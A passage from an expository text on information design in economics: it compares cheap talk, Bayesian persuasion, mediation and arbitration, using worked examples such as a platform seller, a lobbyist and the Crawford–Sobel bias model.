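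The two columns differ in how much sales vary and how much of that variance comes from the state. Under persuasion, the variance of sales is 0.25, of which 0.05 comes from the gap between expected sales in state 1 (3 units) and in state 0 (2.4 units). With the mediator, that gap is zero but the total variance is higher, at 0.3125, so the mediator takes more risk than the persuader and achieves less.

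With a mediator, the seller gets a fraction 1/(3 − 6p) of what they could gain from persuasion. This fraction is about a third when p is close to zero, a half when p is 1/6, and nearly one when p is close to 1/3.

At a prior of 1/6, the buyers' combined surplus averages 1 under silence and under the seller's best persuasion signal. It averages about 1.08 with the mediator, because the mediator sometimes tells them that the state is 1. One cheap-talk equilibrium gives them the same surplus as the mediator at this prior. It leaves them with a belief of either 0 or 2/3, and at 2/3 the first two buyers are indifferent and each buys half the time. According to Corrao and Dai, when the prior is below 1/6, the buyers prefer the seller's best device to every cheap-talk equilibrium.

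### What direct talk can achieve

Measuring what a mediator adds in other games requires knowing the sender's best payoff from cheap talk, which Lipnowski and Ravid found a simple way to compute. Let s be any payoff at least as high as what the sender gets under silence. The sender can get s in a cheap-talk equilibrium if and only if some signal, which need not itself be an equilibrium, always gives the sender at least s.

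The "if" part is surprising, because the sender would want to send only the best messages of such a signal. Making those messages less informative solves this problem. If a message leads to a posterior where the sender gets more than s, moving that posterior gradually towards the prior eventually brings the payoff down to s or lower. If the payoff jumps past s on the way, the receiver is indifferent at the jump and can randomise to give the sender exactly s. After this adjustment, every message gives the sender s, so the sender is willing to send any of them.

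In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 3/4 likely to be the good one, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and nothing from the status quo. If it revealed the state, it would get 1 or 2, so it can secure 1. It cannot secure more, because that would require every message to favour reform 2.

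In the equilibrium that gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and with probability 1/3 when it isn't. After this recommendation, the lawmaker believes reform 2 is good with probability 3/4, so the lawmaker is indifferent and adopts it half the time. Otherwise, the think tank recommends reform 1, which the lawmaker always adopts. Both recommendations give the think tank the same expected payoff of 1.

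In general, the sender's best cheap-talk payoff is the highest s for which the prior is a weighted average of beliefs that give the sender at least s. As the prior varies, this payoff traces the quasiconcave envelope of the sender's payoff curve, which is the lowest quasiconcave function on or above the curve. A function is quasiconcave if, for every s, the set of beliefs where it is at least s is convex. With two states, the envelope fills each valley up to the lower of the highest peak on its left and the highest peak on its right.

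Concavification, the corresponding method for persuasion, can connect points on the payoff curve with any straight line, whereas cheap talk can use only horizontal lines. With a prior of 1/2, the think tank could get 5/3 by persuasion, because the line from a payoff of 1 at belief 0 to a payoff of 2 at belief 3/4 has height 5/3 at belief 1/2.

In finite games, Lipnowski and Ravid show that at almost every prior, either cheap talk gives the sender the best payoff possible at any belief, or commitment would strictly help. If the cheap-talk payoff is below that maximum, it is usually constant around the prior. With commitment, the sender can then split the prior between a nearby belief, where talk still gives the same payoff, and a belief that gives the maximum. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) similarly shows that when the sender's payoff ignores the state,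 a cheap-talk outcome is efficient if and only if the receiver takes the sender's favourite action with certainty.

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) gives a test that also covers senders who care about the state. In finite games, except for coincidental payoffs, the sender does as well with cheap talk as with persuasion if and only if some optimal persuasion signal involves no randomisation by the sender. Under such a signal, the receiver typically strictly prefers each action it takes. If the sender preferred the action after another message in some state, it could raise its payoff by occasionally sending that message instead, since the receiver's responses would not change. The signal would then not be optimal, so the sender must be willing to follow it without commitment.

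"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor's best signal always reports guilt when the defendant is guilty, and reports it at random, with probability 3/7, when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants. If the prosecutor cannot commit to the signal, the judge convicts none.

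Kamenica and Lin also calculate that with two actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible pairs of preferences.

### Why the mediator can't match persuasion

Corrao and Dai prove that with transparent motives, a mediator can give the sender the persuasion payoff only if cheap talk can too. So whenever commitment would give the sender more than cheap talk does, the sender gets less than the persuasion payoff under any mediator who must rely on the sender's unverifiable report.

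The proof changes the probabilities of an honest device. Take a distribution of pairs (q, v) that a mediator can produce, with average payoff v̄, and multiply the probability of each pair by 1 + ε(v − v̄), where ε is a small positive number. This makes the messages that are good for the sender more frequent and the bad ones rarer. The probabilities still sum to one, because v − v̄ averages to zero. The receiver's beliefs after each message stay the same, so the same responses remain optimal. The average belief becomes

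p + ε Cov[v, q] = p,

because the covariance is zero. A sender who could commit could therefore use the new distribution, and its payoff would be

v̄ + ε Var[v].

If the original device already gave the sender its persuasion payoff, this could not improve on it, so Var[v] would have to be zero. But a distribution with zero variance meets the conditions for cheap talk.

On the platform with a prior of 1/6, the variance is 0.3125. Setting ε to 0.4 changes the probabilities of beliefs 0, 1/3 and 1 to 0.5625, 0.40625 and 0.03125, and expected sales rise from 2.25 to 2.375. Setting ε to 0.8 reduces the probability of belief 1 to zero and makes the other two equally likely. This is the persuasion signal, and it gives expected sales of 2.5.

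The result depends on transparent motives. In the Forges game, the sender gets 3 from cheap talk but 4 with a mediator, the same as under persuasion. The reweighting argument fails there because the two types disagree about the receiver's actions. In device 3, for example, the receiver plays j3 at belief 2/3 and j2 at belief 1/3. The sender's payoff, averaged over the types the receiver considers possible, is 4 in both cases, so the argument has no variance to use. But type H prefers j3 and type L prefers j2, which is why the same probabilities failed in direct talk.

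The result still holds when the sender's payoff depends on the state, provided that each type's payoff is a positive multiple of a common function of the action, plus a constant. The multiple and the constant may both depend on the type. All types then rank lotteries over actions in the same way.

The result also requires a public message if there are several receivers. Suppose two receivers hold beliefs q1 and q2 about a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that their decisions give the sender q1² − 2q2. The sender would like to tell the first receiver everything, and on average it doesn't care what the second learns. A mediator can always tell the first receiver the state, and tell the second with probability 1/2. Reporting state 1 instead of state 0 then raises the payoff from the first receiver by 1 and lowers the payoff from the second by 1, so the sender is willing to report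 honestly, and it gets its persuasion payoff of −0.5. If the sender sent each receiver a private message itself, it would always tell the first that the state was 1, so the first receiver would learn nothing and the sender would get −0.75.

Hard evidence removes the limit in another way. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Mediated Disclosure*, study senders who can submit documents that only some types possess. If the sender's payoff ignores the state, a mediator can achieve the persuasion payoff for every receiver if and only if each type has a document that no other type can submit. The mediator asks for that document and randomises as the persuasion signal would. If the sender submits anything else, the mediator recommends the action the sender likes least among those the signal uses. The receiver sees only the recommendation, so it can't tell whether the sender is being punished.

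With such evidence, different types no longer need to have the same expected payoff, and the covariance can be positive. At a prior of 1/6, the seller on the platform would need a certificate only for state 1, because a state-0 seller wants to claim state 1. At priors above 2/3, a state-1 seller wants to claim state 0, so the seller would need a certificate for state 0. Whitmeyer and Zhang's condition covers every type because any type might be the one that others want to imitate. If the sender's payoff depends on the state, the types must also never rank two actions in strictly opposite orders, because otherwise there may be no punishment that deters them all.

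### When the mediator beats direct talk

In the platform example, a mediator who can't verify anything still improved on talk when the prior was below 1/3. This worked because the good belief, 1/3, was close to the prior, and the bad belief, 1, was further away in the same direction.

A belief's distance from the prior affects its contribution to the covariance. A message that leads to belief q and payoff v contributes (v − s)(q − p), weighted by the message's probability, where p is the prior and s is the sender's best cheap-talk payoff at p. A loss at a distant belief therefore offsets a larger gain at a near one. At a prior of 1/6, the belief 1/3 is 1/6 away and the belief 1 is 5/6 away, so one lost sale at belief 1 offsets five extra sales at belief 1/3. This is why the beliefs 1/3 and 1 have probabilities 0.3125 and 0.0625, a ratio of five to one.

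Corrao and Dai call the general condition directional improvability. It holds at p if there are beliefs q⁺ and q⁻ such that q⁺ lies on the line segment between p and q⁻, cheap talk at q⁺ can give the sender more than s, and cheap talk at q⁻ can give the sender less than s. Suppose q⁺ is a fraction λ of the way from p to q⁻. To balance the covariance, the expected loss at q⁻ needs to be only λ times the expected gain at q⁺, so the sender keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the gain.

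Both beliefs lie on the same side of the prior, so the device needs a third belief on the opposite side to make the average equal p. At that belief, the sender must be able to get s through cheap talk, or the sender's incentives would no longer balance. Corrao and Dai say that full-dimensionality holds at p if such a belief exists for every direction the mediator could choose. It holds whenever the best cheap-talk payoff is constant around p, which is true for almost every prior in games with finitely many actions. Directional improvability is always necessary for a mediator to improve on cheap talk. It is also sufficient when full-dimensionality holds. Otherwise, it is sufficient only if the third belief exists for the direction in question.

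To see why the condition is necessary, take any device that gives the sender more than s on average. Let A be its expected gain from messages that pay more than s and B its expected loss from those that pay less, so A is greater than B. If B were zero, the covariance condition would make p a weighted average of beliefs that all pay more than s. The sender could then get more than s from talk alone, which contradicts the definition of s. So B is positive. Now average the good beliefs, weighting each by its share of the gain, and average the bad beliefs by their share of the loss. Zero covariance requires

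A × (good average − p) = B × (bad average − p).

The two averages therefore lie in the same direction from p, and the good one is closer because A is greater than B.

The condition explains why a mediator doesn't help the think tank. At a prior of 1/2, the think tank gets more than 1 only if the lawmaker's belief in reform 2 is at least 3/4. Beliefs above 3/4 give the lawmaker even more reason to adopt reform 2, so none of them is bad for the think tank. Mediation therefore gives the think tank 1, the same as talk, although persuasion would give it 5/3.

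On the platform, the same is true if the prior is above 2/3. The seller then sells one unit through direct talk. Sales can't fall below that, so the platform can't threaten the seller with lower sales, although persuasion would raise expected sales to 7 − 6p.

A platform that also controls the price can threaten to give the product away. Suppose the prior is 5/6 and the seller wants to maximize revenue. If the seller chooses the price and the message itself, its best revenue is 1, the same as from revealing state 1 and charging the third buyer 1. A platform that commits to both can earn more by randomizing over three combinations. With probability 15/21, it induces belief 1 and charges 1, which brings in 1. With probability 5/21, it induces belief 1/2 and charges 1/2, so all three buyers buy and revenue is 1.5. With probability 1/21, it reveals state 0 and charges nothing. This plan satisfies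 the covariance condition and gives an average revenue of 15/14, or about 1.07.

With two states, the same reasoning yields the best device. The good belief should be as close to the prior as possible for the payoff it gives, and the bad belief as far away as possible. The third belief should also be far from the prior, so that the device can induce it with less probability. If the receiver has finitely many actions, the only beliefs that can qualify are those at which its best response changes and the two that assign probability one to a state. The best device can then be found by comparing a short list of triples of these beliefs.

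The covariance condition also lowers the number of messages the mediator needs. With K types, Bayes plausibility imposes K − 1 independent conditions, zero covariance imposes another K − 1, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one adds the last. Some optimal device uses no more messages than these 2K − 1 conditions. Salamanca Lugo's bound for senders in general was K², so with ten types, transparent motives lower the bound from 100 messages to 19.

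### A lobbyist and a cautious policymaker

Corrao and Dai apply these results to lobbying. A policymaker can keep the status quo or adopt one of several new policies, each suited to a different state. The lobbyist knows the state but always prefers a higher-numbered policy and likes the status quo least.

In one example, there are three equally likely states, and new policies 1, 2 and 3 each fit a different state. The policymaker gains 1 from the policy that fits the state, loses 3 from either of the other two, and gets 0 from the status quo. It therefore adopts a new policy only if the matching state is at least 3/4 likely. The lobbyist gets 1 from policy 1, 2 from policy 2, 3 from policy 3, and 0 from the status quo.

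The lobbyist can get a payoff of at most 1 by direct talk. To get more, it would need every message to make the policymaker willing to adopt policy 2 or 3. State 1 would then have a probability of at most 1/4 after every message, which is impossible because these probabilities must average to its prior probability of 1/3.

The best device for the lobbyist is the following:

| Report | Status quo | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lobbyist's expected payoff |
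|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 | 18/11 |
| State 2 | 2/11 | 0 | 9/11 | 0 | 18/11 |
| State 3 | 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 6/11 | 18/11 |

Each of the three reports gives the lobbyist an expected payoff of 18/11, or about 1.64. Falsely reporting state 3 may get the lobbyist its favourite policy, but it also carries a large risk of no policy change. When the mediator recommends policy 2 or 3, the matching state has probability exactly 3/4, so the policymaker is willing to follow. When the mediator recommends the status quo, no state has probability above 5/7, and the policymaker prefers to change nothing.

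To confirm that no device does better, let R be the lobbyist's expected payoff, which must be the same for every report. In state 3, the mediator can recommend policy 3 with probability at most R/3, or the lobbyist would get more than R. Obedience then limits the probability of policy 3 in state 1 to a third of that, R/9. Similarly, the probability of policy 2 in state 1 is at most R/6. The lobbyist therefore gets at most 1 + R/6 + 2R/9 in state 1. Since this must be at least R, R can't exceed 18/11.

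Persuasion would give the lobbyist an expected payoff of 7/3, or about 2.33. The policymaker would adopt policies 2 and 3 with probability 4/9 each, and policy 1 with probability 1/9.

How much a mediator helps depends on how much the policymaker loses from a wrong policy. If that loss were 1.5 instead of 3, the policymaker would adopt a policy once the probability that it was right reached 0.6. The lobbyist could then get 2 from direct talk, because messages could leave the policymaker assigning probability 1/3 to state 1 and still lead to policy 2 or 3. A mediator would add nothing, because only policy 3 gives the lobbyist more than 2, and making the policymaker more certain of state 3 would still lead to policy 3. Persuasion, however, would raise the lobbyist's payoff to 23/9, or about 2.56.

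With n states and n new policies, Corrao and Dai find the same pattern at almost every prior. If the prior is a weighted average of beliefs that all support policy n, the lobbyist gets its favourite policy without help. If it is instead a weighted average of beliefs that each support one of the two highest policies, verification would help the lobbyist but a mediator wouldn't. At all other priors, both would help. When a wrong policy would do more damage, the set of beliefs that support each policy is smaller, so a mediator is useful at more priors. Corrao and Dai suggest this is one reason lobbyists use intermediaries when the damage would be serious.

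## How much noise helps when the sender wants a higher action

The lobbyist in the last example prefers a higher-numbered policy in every state. Many advisers want a higher action than the receiver does, but only up to a point. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a regional manager who knows the local suppliers and crews and advises headquarters on the size of a new production line. The manager wants a somewhat larger line than headquarters would choose with the same knowledge, but not the largest possible one.

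The standard model of such advice is the uniform-quadratic version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses an action y, which is also a number, and gets a payoff of −(y − θ)², so it wants the action to equal the state. The sender gets −(y − θ − b)², where b > 0 is its bias, so its favourite action is θ + b.

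With these losses, the receiver's best action is the average state given what it knows, and its expected loss is the remaining variance of the state. In the silent game, it plays 1/2 and has an expected loss of 1/12. A mediator can reduce this loss whenever the bias is below 1/2, by an amount that can be calculated exactly in this model.

### Direct talk in intervals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel proved that in every cheap-talk equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the true state. The receiver then plays the midpoint of that interval.

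The bias determines the lengths of the intervals. Suppose an interval of length ℓ ends at state t and the next one, of length ℓ′, begins there. A sender at the boundary must be indifferent between the two midpoints, t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, so its favourite action t + b must lie halfway between them. This gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The sender's reports are therefore less precise about higher states.

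If there are j intervals, the lowest has length 1/j − 2b(j − 1), which must be positive. Two intervals therefore require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. At 1/4 or above, direct talk in a single round conveys nothing. The receiver's loss with j intervals is

1/(12j²) + b²(j² − 1)/3.

Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, so the comparisons below use that one. With a bias of 0.1, for example, its intervals are 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.0308.

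### Variance as a price

A mediator can offer the sender lotteries over actions. If a lottery has mean m and variance s², a sender of type θ expects to lose s² + (m − θ − b)². Variance hurts every type equally, but higher types value a higher mean more. The mediator can therefore attach variance to high actions, as a seller charges more for a larger quantity. Like the burned money in an earlier example, variance deters exaggeration, but it also hurts the receiver.

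Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, used this to find the best that any mediator can do. Let m(θ) be the mean action after an honest report of θ, and let L(θ) be that type's expected loss. They show that honesty is equivalent to two conditions. The mean action must never fall as the state rises, and the losses of different types must be linked by

L(θ) = L(0) − 2 ∫ (m(t) − t − b) dt, where the integral runs from 0 to θ.

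The link holds because each type's best report is the honest one. If the type rises slightly, adjusting the report has no first-order effect on the sender's loss, so the loss changes only because the sender's favourite action has moved.

Obedience requires each recommended action y to equal the average state given that recommendation, so the recommendations average 1/2. If v is their variance, the average of θy is v + 1/4. The receiver's expected loss R is 1/12 − v, since the state's variance is 1/12 and the recommendations reduce it by v on average. The sender's expected loss is R + b², because the receiver's errors average to zero and the bias adds b².

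Averaging the honesty equation over all states and substituting the values from obedience gives

R + b² = L(0) + 2v + b − 1/6.

Since v = 1/12 − R, this simplifies to

R = b(1 − b)/3 + L(0)/3.

The receiver's loss thus depends on the device only through L(0), the loss of the lowest type. Since L(0) can't be negative, the receiver loses at least b(1 − b)/3, so its payoff is at most −b(1 − b)/3. A device reaches this bound if and only if the lowest type gets its favourite action, b, for certain.

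Goltsman and colleagues compare the result to revenue equivalence in auction theory, where the allocation of the goods and the lowest type's payoff determine a seller's revenue. Here the lowest type's payoff alone is enough, because obedience removes the remaining freedom.

The formula also implies that no mediator can help if the bias exceeds 1/2. The mean action never falls as the state rises, and it averages 1/2, so the lowest type's mean action is at most 1/2. That type's loss is then at least (b − 1/2)². Putting this into the formula gives R ≥ 1/12, which is the loss without communication.

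The sender's average loss is always R + b², so the same devices are best for both players before the sender learns the state. In the Forges game, however, the receiver's best device left the sender 0.4 worse off. A sender who could commit to a signal would reveal the state and lose b². The value of verifiability is therefore b(1 − b)/3 for biases up to 1/2, and a mediator who has to ask the sender for the state never does as well as a sender who can commit.

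### Where direct talk falls short

The same formula measures the shortfall of direct talk. With j intervals, the lowest type gets the midpoint of the lowest interval, which differs from its favourite action by 1/(2j) − bj. The value of mediation over a single round of talk is therefore

(1/(2j) − bj)² / 3.

The gain from mediation over direct talk is zero when the sender's bias b equals 1/(2j²), where j is the number of intervals. These biases are 1/2, 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At these values the lowest interval has length 2b, so its midpoint is b. Jain and Roy observe that direct talk matches mediation at exactly one bias for each number of intervals and does worse at all others.

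Direct talk falls furthest short of mediation when it is about to lose an interval, at biases of 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. At those biases the action the lowest type gets differs from its favourite by exactly b, and at all other biases it differs by less. A mediator therefore reduces either player's expected loss by at most b²/3. The receiver's loss from direct talk at those biases is b/3. The best mediator removes a fraction b of that loss, which is a quarter at a bias of 1/4 but only a twelfth at 1/12, so it helps little when the bias is small.

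### The best device at a bias of 1/4

A bias of 1/4 is where the mediator helps most. Direct talk in one round achieves nothing there, and the following device is optimal:

| Reported state | Probability of recommending 1/4 | Probability of recommending 7/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With probability 0.1, the mediator recommends 1/4 regardless of the report. Otherwise, it recommends 1/4 if the reported state is below 1/6 and 7/12 if it is above.

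To check that the sender reports honestly, consider type 1/6. Its favourite action is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, which is 1/6 away from both 1/4 and 7/12, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Lower types have lower favourite actions and prefer 1/4, while higher types prefer 7/12. The random tenth doesn't affect the comparison because no report can change it.

Obedience is easy to check for the recommendation 7/12. It comes only from states between 1/6 and 1, whose average is 7/12. The recommendation 1/4 comes from low states with probability 1/6 and from high states with probability 0.1 × 5/6 = 1/12. The low states average 1/12 and the high ones 7/12, so the average state after this recommendation is

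(1/6 × 1/12 + 1/12 × 7/12) / (1/6 + 1/12) = 1/4.

The receiver is therefore willing to follow both recommendations. Without the noise, the receiver would learn from a recommendation of 1/4 that the state is below 1/6, and would play 1/12 instead. A sender of type 1/6 would then claim a higher state. The noise mixes an occasional high state in with the low ones, which raises the receiver's response to exactly the action the lowest type wants.

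The mediator recommends action 1/4 with probability 1/4 and action 7/12 with probability 3/4, so the variance of the action is 1/4 × 3/4 × (1/3)² = 1/48. The receiver's loss falls from 1/12 to 1/12 − 1/48 = 1/16, which equals b(1 − b)/3.

For smaller biases, the optimal device has the same form with more steps. It can recommend the low action b after any report, and its higher recommendations depend on which interval contains the reported state. Goltsman and colleagues show that for biases below 1/2, every optimal device randomises after some reports, except at the special biases where direct talk is already optimal.

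### A faulty line does the same job

In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues found this device and interpreted it as a bad connection rather than a mediator. The sender transmits a number between 0 and 1. With a small probability, the line replaces it with a random number, and the receiver can't tell whether this has happened.

At a bias of 1/4, the best error rate is 10 percent. All types above 1/6 send the same number, say 0.9, and all types below 1/6 send a random number other than 0.9. The chance that an error produces exactly 0.9 is zero, so a receiver who sees 0.9 knows that the state is above 1/6 and plays 7/12. Any other number may come from a low type or from an error, so the receiver plays 1/4.

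At a bias of 0.1, noise also increases the number of intervals the states are divided into, from two under direct talk to three at the best error rate of 1 in 126. The intervals are 0 to 0.04, 0.04 to 0.32, and 0.32 to 1, for which the receiver plays 0.10, 0.18 and 0.66 respectively. The receiver's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, again the lowest possible.

Blume and colleagues split this improvement into three effects. The finer division alone would reduce the loss to 0.0280. Errors destroy some information, which adds 0.0004. The receiver also can't tell an error from a real message, so it plays a compromise action after hearing from the lowest types. This adds another 0.0015, but it also keeps the low types honest.

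A small enough error rate improves on direct talk at every bias below 1/2, except the special values 1/8, 1/18 and so on. When the bias is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, any error rate below 100 percent allows an equilibrium better than silence. As the bias approaches 1/2, the optimal error rate approaches 25 percent and the benefit approaches zero.

### If the decision is binding

If both players must accept a third party's decision, the obedience constraint disappears and only the honesty constraint remains. Goltsman and colleagues call this arbitration and show that the best rule for the receiver uses no noise. For biases up to 1/2, the arbitrator chooses the sender's favourite action, capped at 1 − b.

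This is the same as delegating the decision to the sender with a cap. Economists had studied such delegation since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s, but they had considered only rules without randomisation. At a bias of 1/4, the sender gets its favourite action in states up to 1/2, and the arbitrator chooses 3/4 in all higher states. The receiver loses (1/4)² in each lower state, which adds 1/32 to its average loss. The higher states add 1/96, for a total of 1/24. The sender's average loss is also 1/24, compared with 1/8 under the best mediator, so both players would gain from committing to the arbitrator's rule.

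They can't reach this outcome by communication alone. If a mediator recommended 0.6 under this rule, the receiver would know the state was 0.35 and would play 0.35 instead.

Goltsman and colleagues explain why an arbitrator shouldn't use noise to pull the action closer to the state. If the arbitrator lowers the mean action by a small amount δ in all states from 0 to t, the receiver gains at most 2bδt. But low types would then exaggerate, so the arbitrator has to make higher reports riskier. The variance of the action must rise steadily to 2δt at state t and stay at least that high in all states above it, which reduces the receiver's payoff by at least δt(2 − t). Since 2b is at most 1 and 2 − t is more than 1, this loss exceeds the gain. A mediator has to accept such losses because obedience rules out the arbitrator's solution.

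The receiver's expected losses under the different arrangements are as follows:

| Bias | Silence | One round of direct talk | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.125 | 0.0833 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0130 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
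| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At small biases, the receiver loses far more from being unable to commit than from lacking a mediator. With a bias of 0.05, a mediator removes less than 1 percent of the receiver's loss under direct talk, while an arbitrator removes 85 percent.

### A second round of talk

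The players may not need a mediator if they can talk twice. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that a short conversation can improve on a single message. Goltsman and colleagues proved that one of Krishna and Morgan's equilibria does as well as the best mediator whenever the bias is at most 1/8.

When the bias is 0.1, the sender first says whether the state is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the receiver plays 0.1. If it is above, the conversation stops with probability 4/9, and the receiver plays 0.6, the average of the remaining states. With probability 5/9, the sender also says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver plays 0.3 if it is below and 0.7 if it is above.

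The favourite action of a sender of type 0.2 is 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If it says "above", it gets 0.3 with probability 5/9 and loses nothing, or gets 0.6 with probability 4/9 and loses 0.09. Its expected loss is again 0.04, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Lower types strictly prefer "below", and higher types strictly prefer "above". In the second round, a sender of type 0.4 is indifferent between 0.3 and 0.7 because its favourite action, 0.5, is halfway between them. The lowest type gets its favourite action of 0.1 for certain, so by the formula above the receiver's loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator.

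The players can generate the random stop themselves. For example, each names a number from 1 to 9 at the moment the sender makes its first statement. They add the two numbers and divide by 9, and the conversation stops if the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If one player chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the odds. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Like the mediator's noise, the risk that the conversation will stop early deters low types from saying "above".

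### Why talk falls behind above 1/8

For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed limit on its length can match the best mediator. A conversation could match it only if the lowest type got the action b for certain. Goltsman and colleagues show that the types who get b for certain would then form an interval starting at 0, and that no higher type would ever get b. Since the receiver plays the average state, this interval would have to run from 0 to 2b.

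A sender just below state 2b has a favourite action just below 3b. By imitating higher types and always choosing the message that keeps the receiver's estimate lowest, it can guarantee an action between 2b and (1 + 2b)/2, the average of all states above 2b. If the bias exceeds 1/8, the sender prefers every action in this range to b, the action it would get by being honest, so it deviates. At a bias of 1/4, a sender just below state 1/2 would get 1/4 by being honest but could guarantee an action between 1/2 and 3/4, and its favourite is almost 3/4. A mediator avoids this problem by sometimes recommending 1/4 for high states too. In the device above, only types below 1/6 get that action for certain.

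Conversation can still help at such biases. Krishna and Morgan found another equilibrium, in which the sender first reveals whether the state is moderate or extreme. In approximately the best version at a bias of 1/4, the sender says whether the state is between 0.08 and 0.968. If it is, the receiver plays 0.524. Otherwise, with probability 0.55 the conversation stops and the receiver plays 0.31, the average of the extreme states. If the conversation continues, the sender reveals which extreme it is, and the receiver plays 0.04 or 0.984. The lowest type's favourite action is 0.25, and it gets either 0.31, which is slightly too high, or 0.04, which is too low. The receiver's loss is about 0.0697, so two rounds of talk achieve roughly two thirds of the improvement over silence that a mediator could.

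Rounds beyond the second help very little. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, study conversations in which, at each stage, one of the sender's two messages ends the talk and a joint lottery may also end it. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), each extra round strictly improves the best equilibrium of this kind. But even unlimited rounds reduce the loss by at most about 0.00003 compared with two rounds.

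Above 1/√8, no informative equilibrium of this kind exists with finitely many rounds. Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative direct conversation in that range, although a mediator still helps up to 1/2. Chen and colleagues also construct conversations that don't fit their pattern, but they conjecture that none of these does better with two rounds. The proof that talk falls short of mediation above 1/8 also covers only conversations with a fixed maximum length.

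### Other distributions and other biases

The exact numbers depend on the uniform distribution, the squared losses and the constant bias. Goltsman and colleagues report that the link between the receiver's loss and the lowest type's payoff, and the form of the optimal device, extend to distributions whose hazard rate (the density at a state divided by the probability of all higher states) is linear. Blume and colleagues find that noise can also benefit both players when losses are proportional to the distance from the favourite action instead of its square. With more general preferences, noise can make communication possible at somewhat higher biases than direct talk allows, which helps the receiver but may not help the sender.

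How the bias varies with the state can matter more than its average size. Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, keep the squared losses but let the sender's favourite action be a more general function of the state. They find a class of games where the payoff of an extreme type again determines the receiver's payoff. In these games, one round of direct talk is as good as any mediator if the two players agree completely at that extreme state.

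Suppose, for example, that the state is uniform and the sender's favourite action is 9θ/8, so the bias is zero at the bottom and grows with the state. The sender can report which of infinitely many intervals contains the state: 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. Type 1/2 is indifferent between the two adjacent reports because its favourite action, 9/16, is halfway between the interval midpoints 3/8 and 3/4. The same holds at every other boundary. Types close to zero can describe the state almost exactly, and the lowest type gets its favourite action. The receiver's loss is 1/84, and no mediator can reduce it.

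The average bias in such a game can be large. If the sender's favourite action is 2θ, the bias averages 1/2, and a constant bias of that size would make communication useless. Yet direct talk reduces the receiver's loss from 1/12 to 1/21, and a mediator again cannot reduce it further. Alonso and Rantakari show that for any average level of conflict, there are games in which the receiver gains nothing from mediation.

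The bias may also depend on something that neither player knows yet. In Jain and Roy's example, the manager's wish for extra capacity grows with future demand, and headquarters can commission a public forecast before asking for advice. Only the expected bias matters when the manager speaks, and a forecast spreads this expectation over several possible values. With the best mediator, the loss b(1 − b)/3 rises more slowly as the bias grows, so spreading the bias reduces the average loss from imperfect advice. If the expected bias is 1/4, that loss is 1/16. If a forecast reveals a bias of either 0 or 1/2, with equal probability, the average loss is 1/24. Headquarters should therefore publish everything it can learn about demand.

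Under arbitration, the loss b² − 4b³/3 rises at an increasing rate while the bias b is below 1/4, so if all possible biases are below 1/4, a forecast makes the advice less valuable on average. With direct talk, the best forecast may be deliberately vague. Jain and Roy show that it avoids leaving the expected bias at a value such as 1/12, where the number of messages available to the manager is about to fall.

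## When the receiver has private information too

Receivers often have private information too. A buyer knows their own tastes, and a firm weighing a proposal knows what else it could do with the money. A mediator can then question both the sender and the receiver, and base its recommendation on both answers. This lets the receiver cheat in a new way, by lying to get a more revealing recommendation and then choosing a different action from the one recommended.

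### A larger table and a new constraint

Suppose the receiver has a private type t, drawn with probability r(t) independently of the sender's type k. A device now fixes δ(j | k, t), the probability of recommending action j for each pair of reports. The outcome is a table with one row for each pair of types.

The sender doesn't know t, so it averages over the receiver's types. It is honest if, for every k and k′,

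Σ r(t) δ(j | k, t) U(k, t, j) ≥ Σ r(t) δ(j | k′, t) U(k, t, j), where both sums run over t and j.

The receiver's constraint has to cover what it says and what it does afterwards. Let f be a plan that assigns an action f(j) to each recommendation j. For every true type t, every report t′ and every plan f,

Σ p(k) δ(j | k, t) V(k, t, j) ≥ Σ p(k) δ(j | k, t′) V(k, t, f(j)), where both sums run over k and j.

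If t′ = t, this is the earlier obedience constraint. If f(j) = j for every j, it rules out misreporting and then obeying. The remaining cases rule out double deviations, in which the receiver misreports and then disobeys. Bergemann and Morris list all three kinds of constraint for a designer who knows the state but has to ask the receiver for its type.

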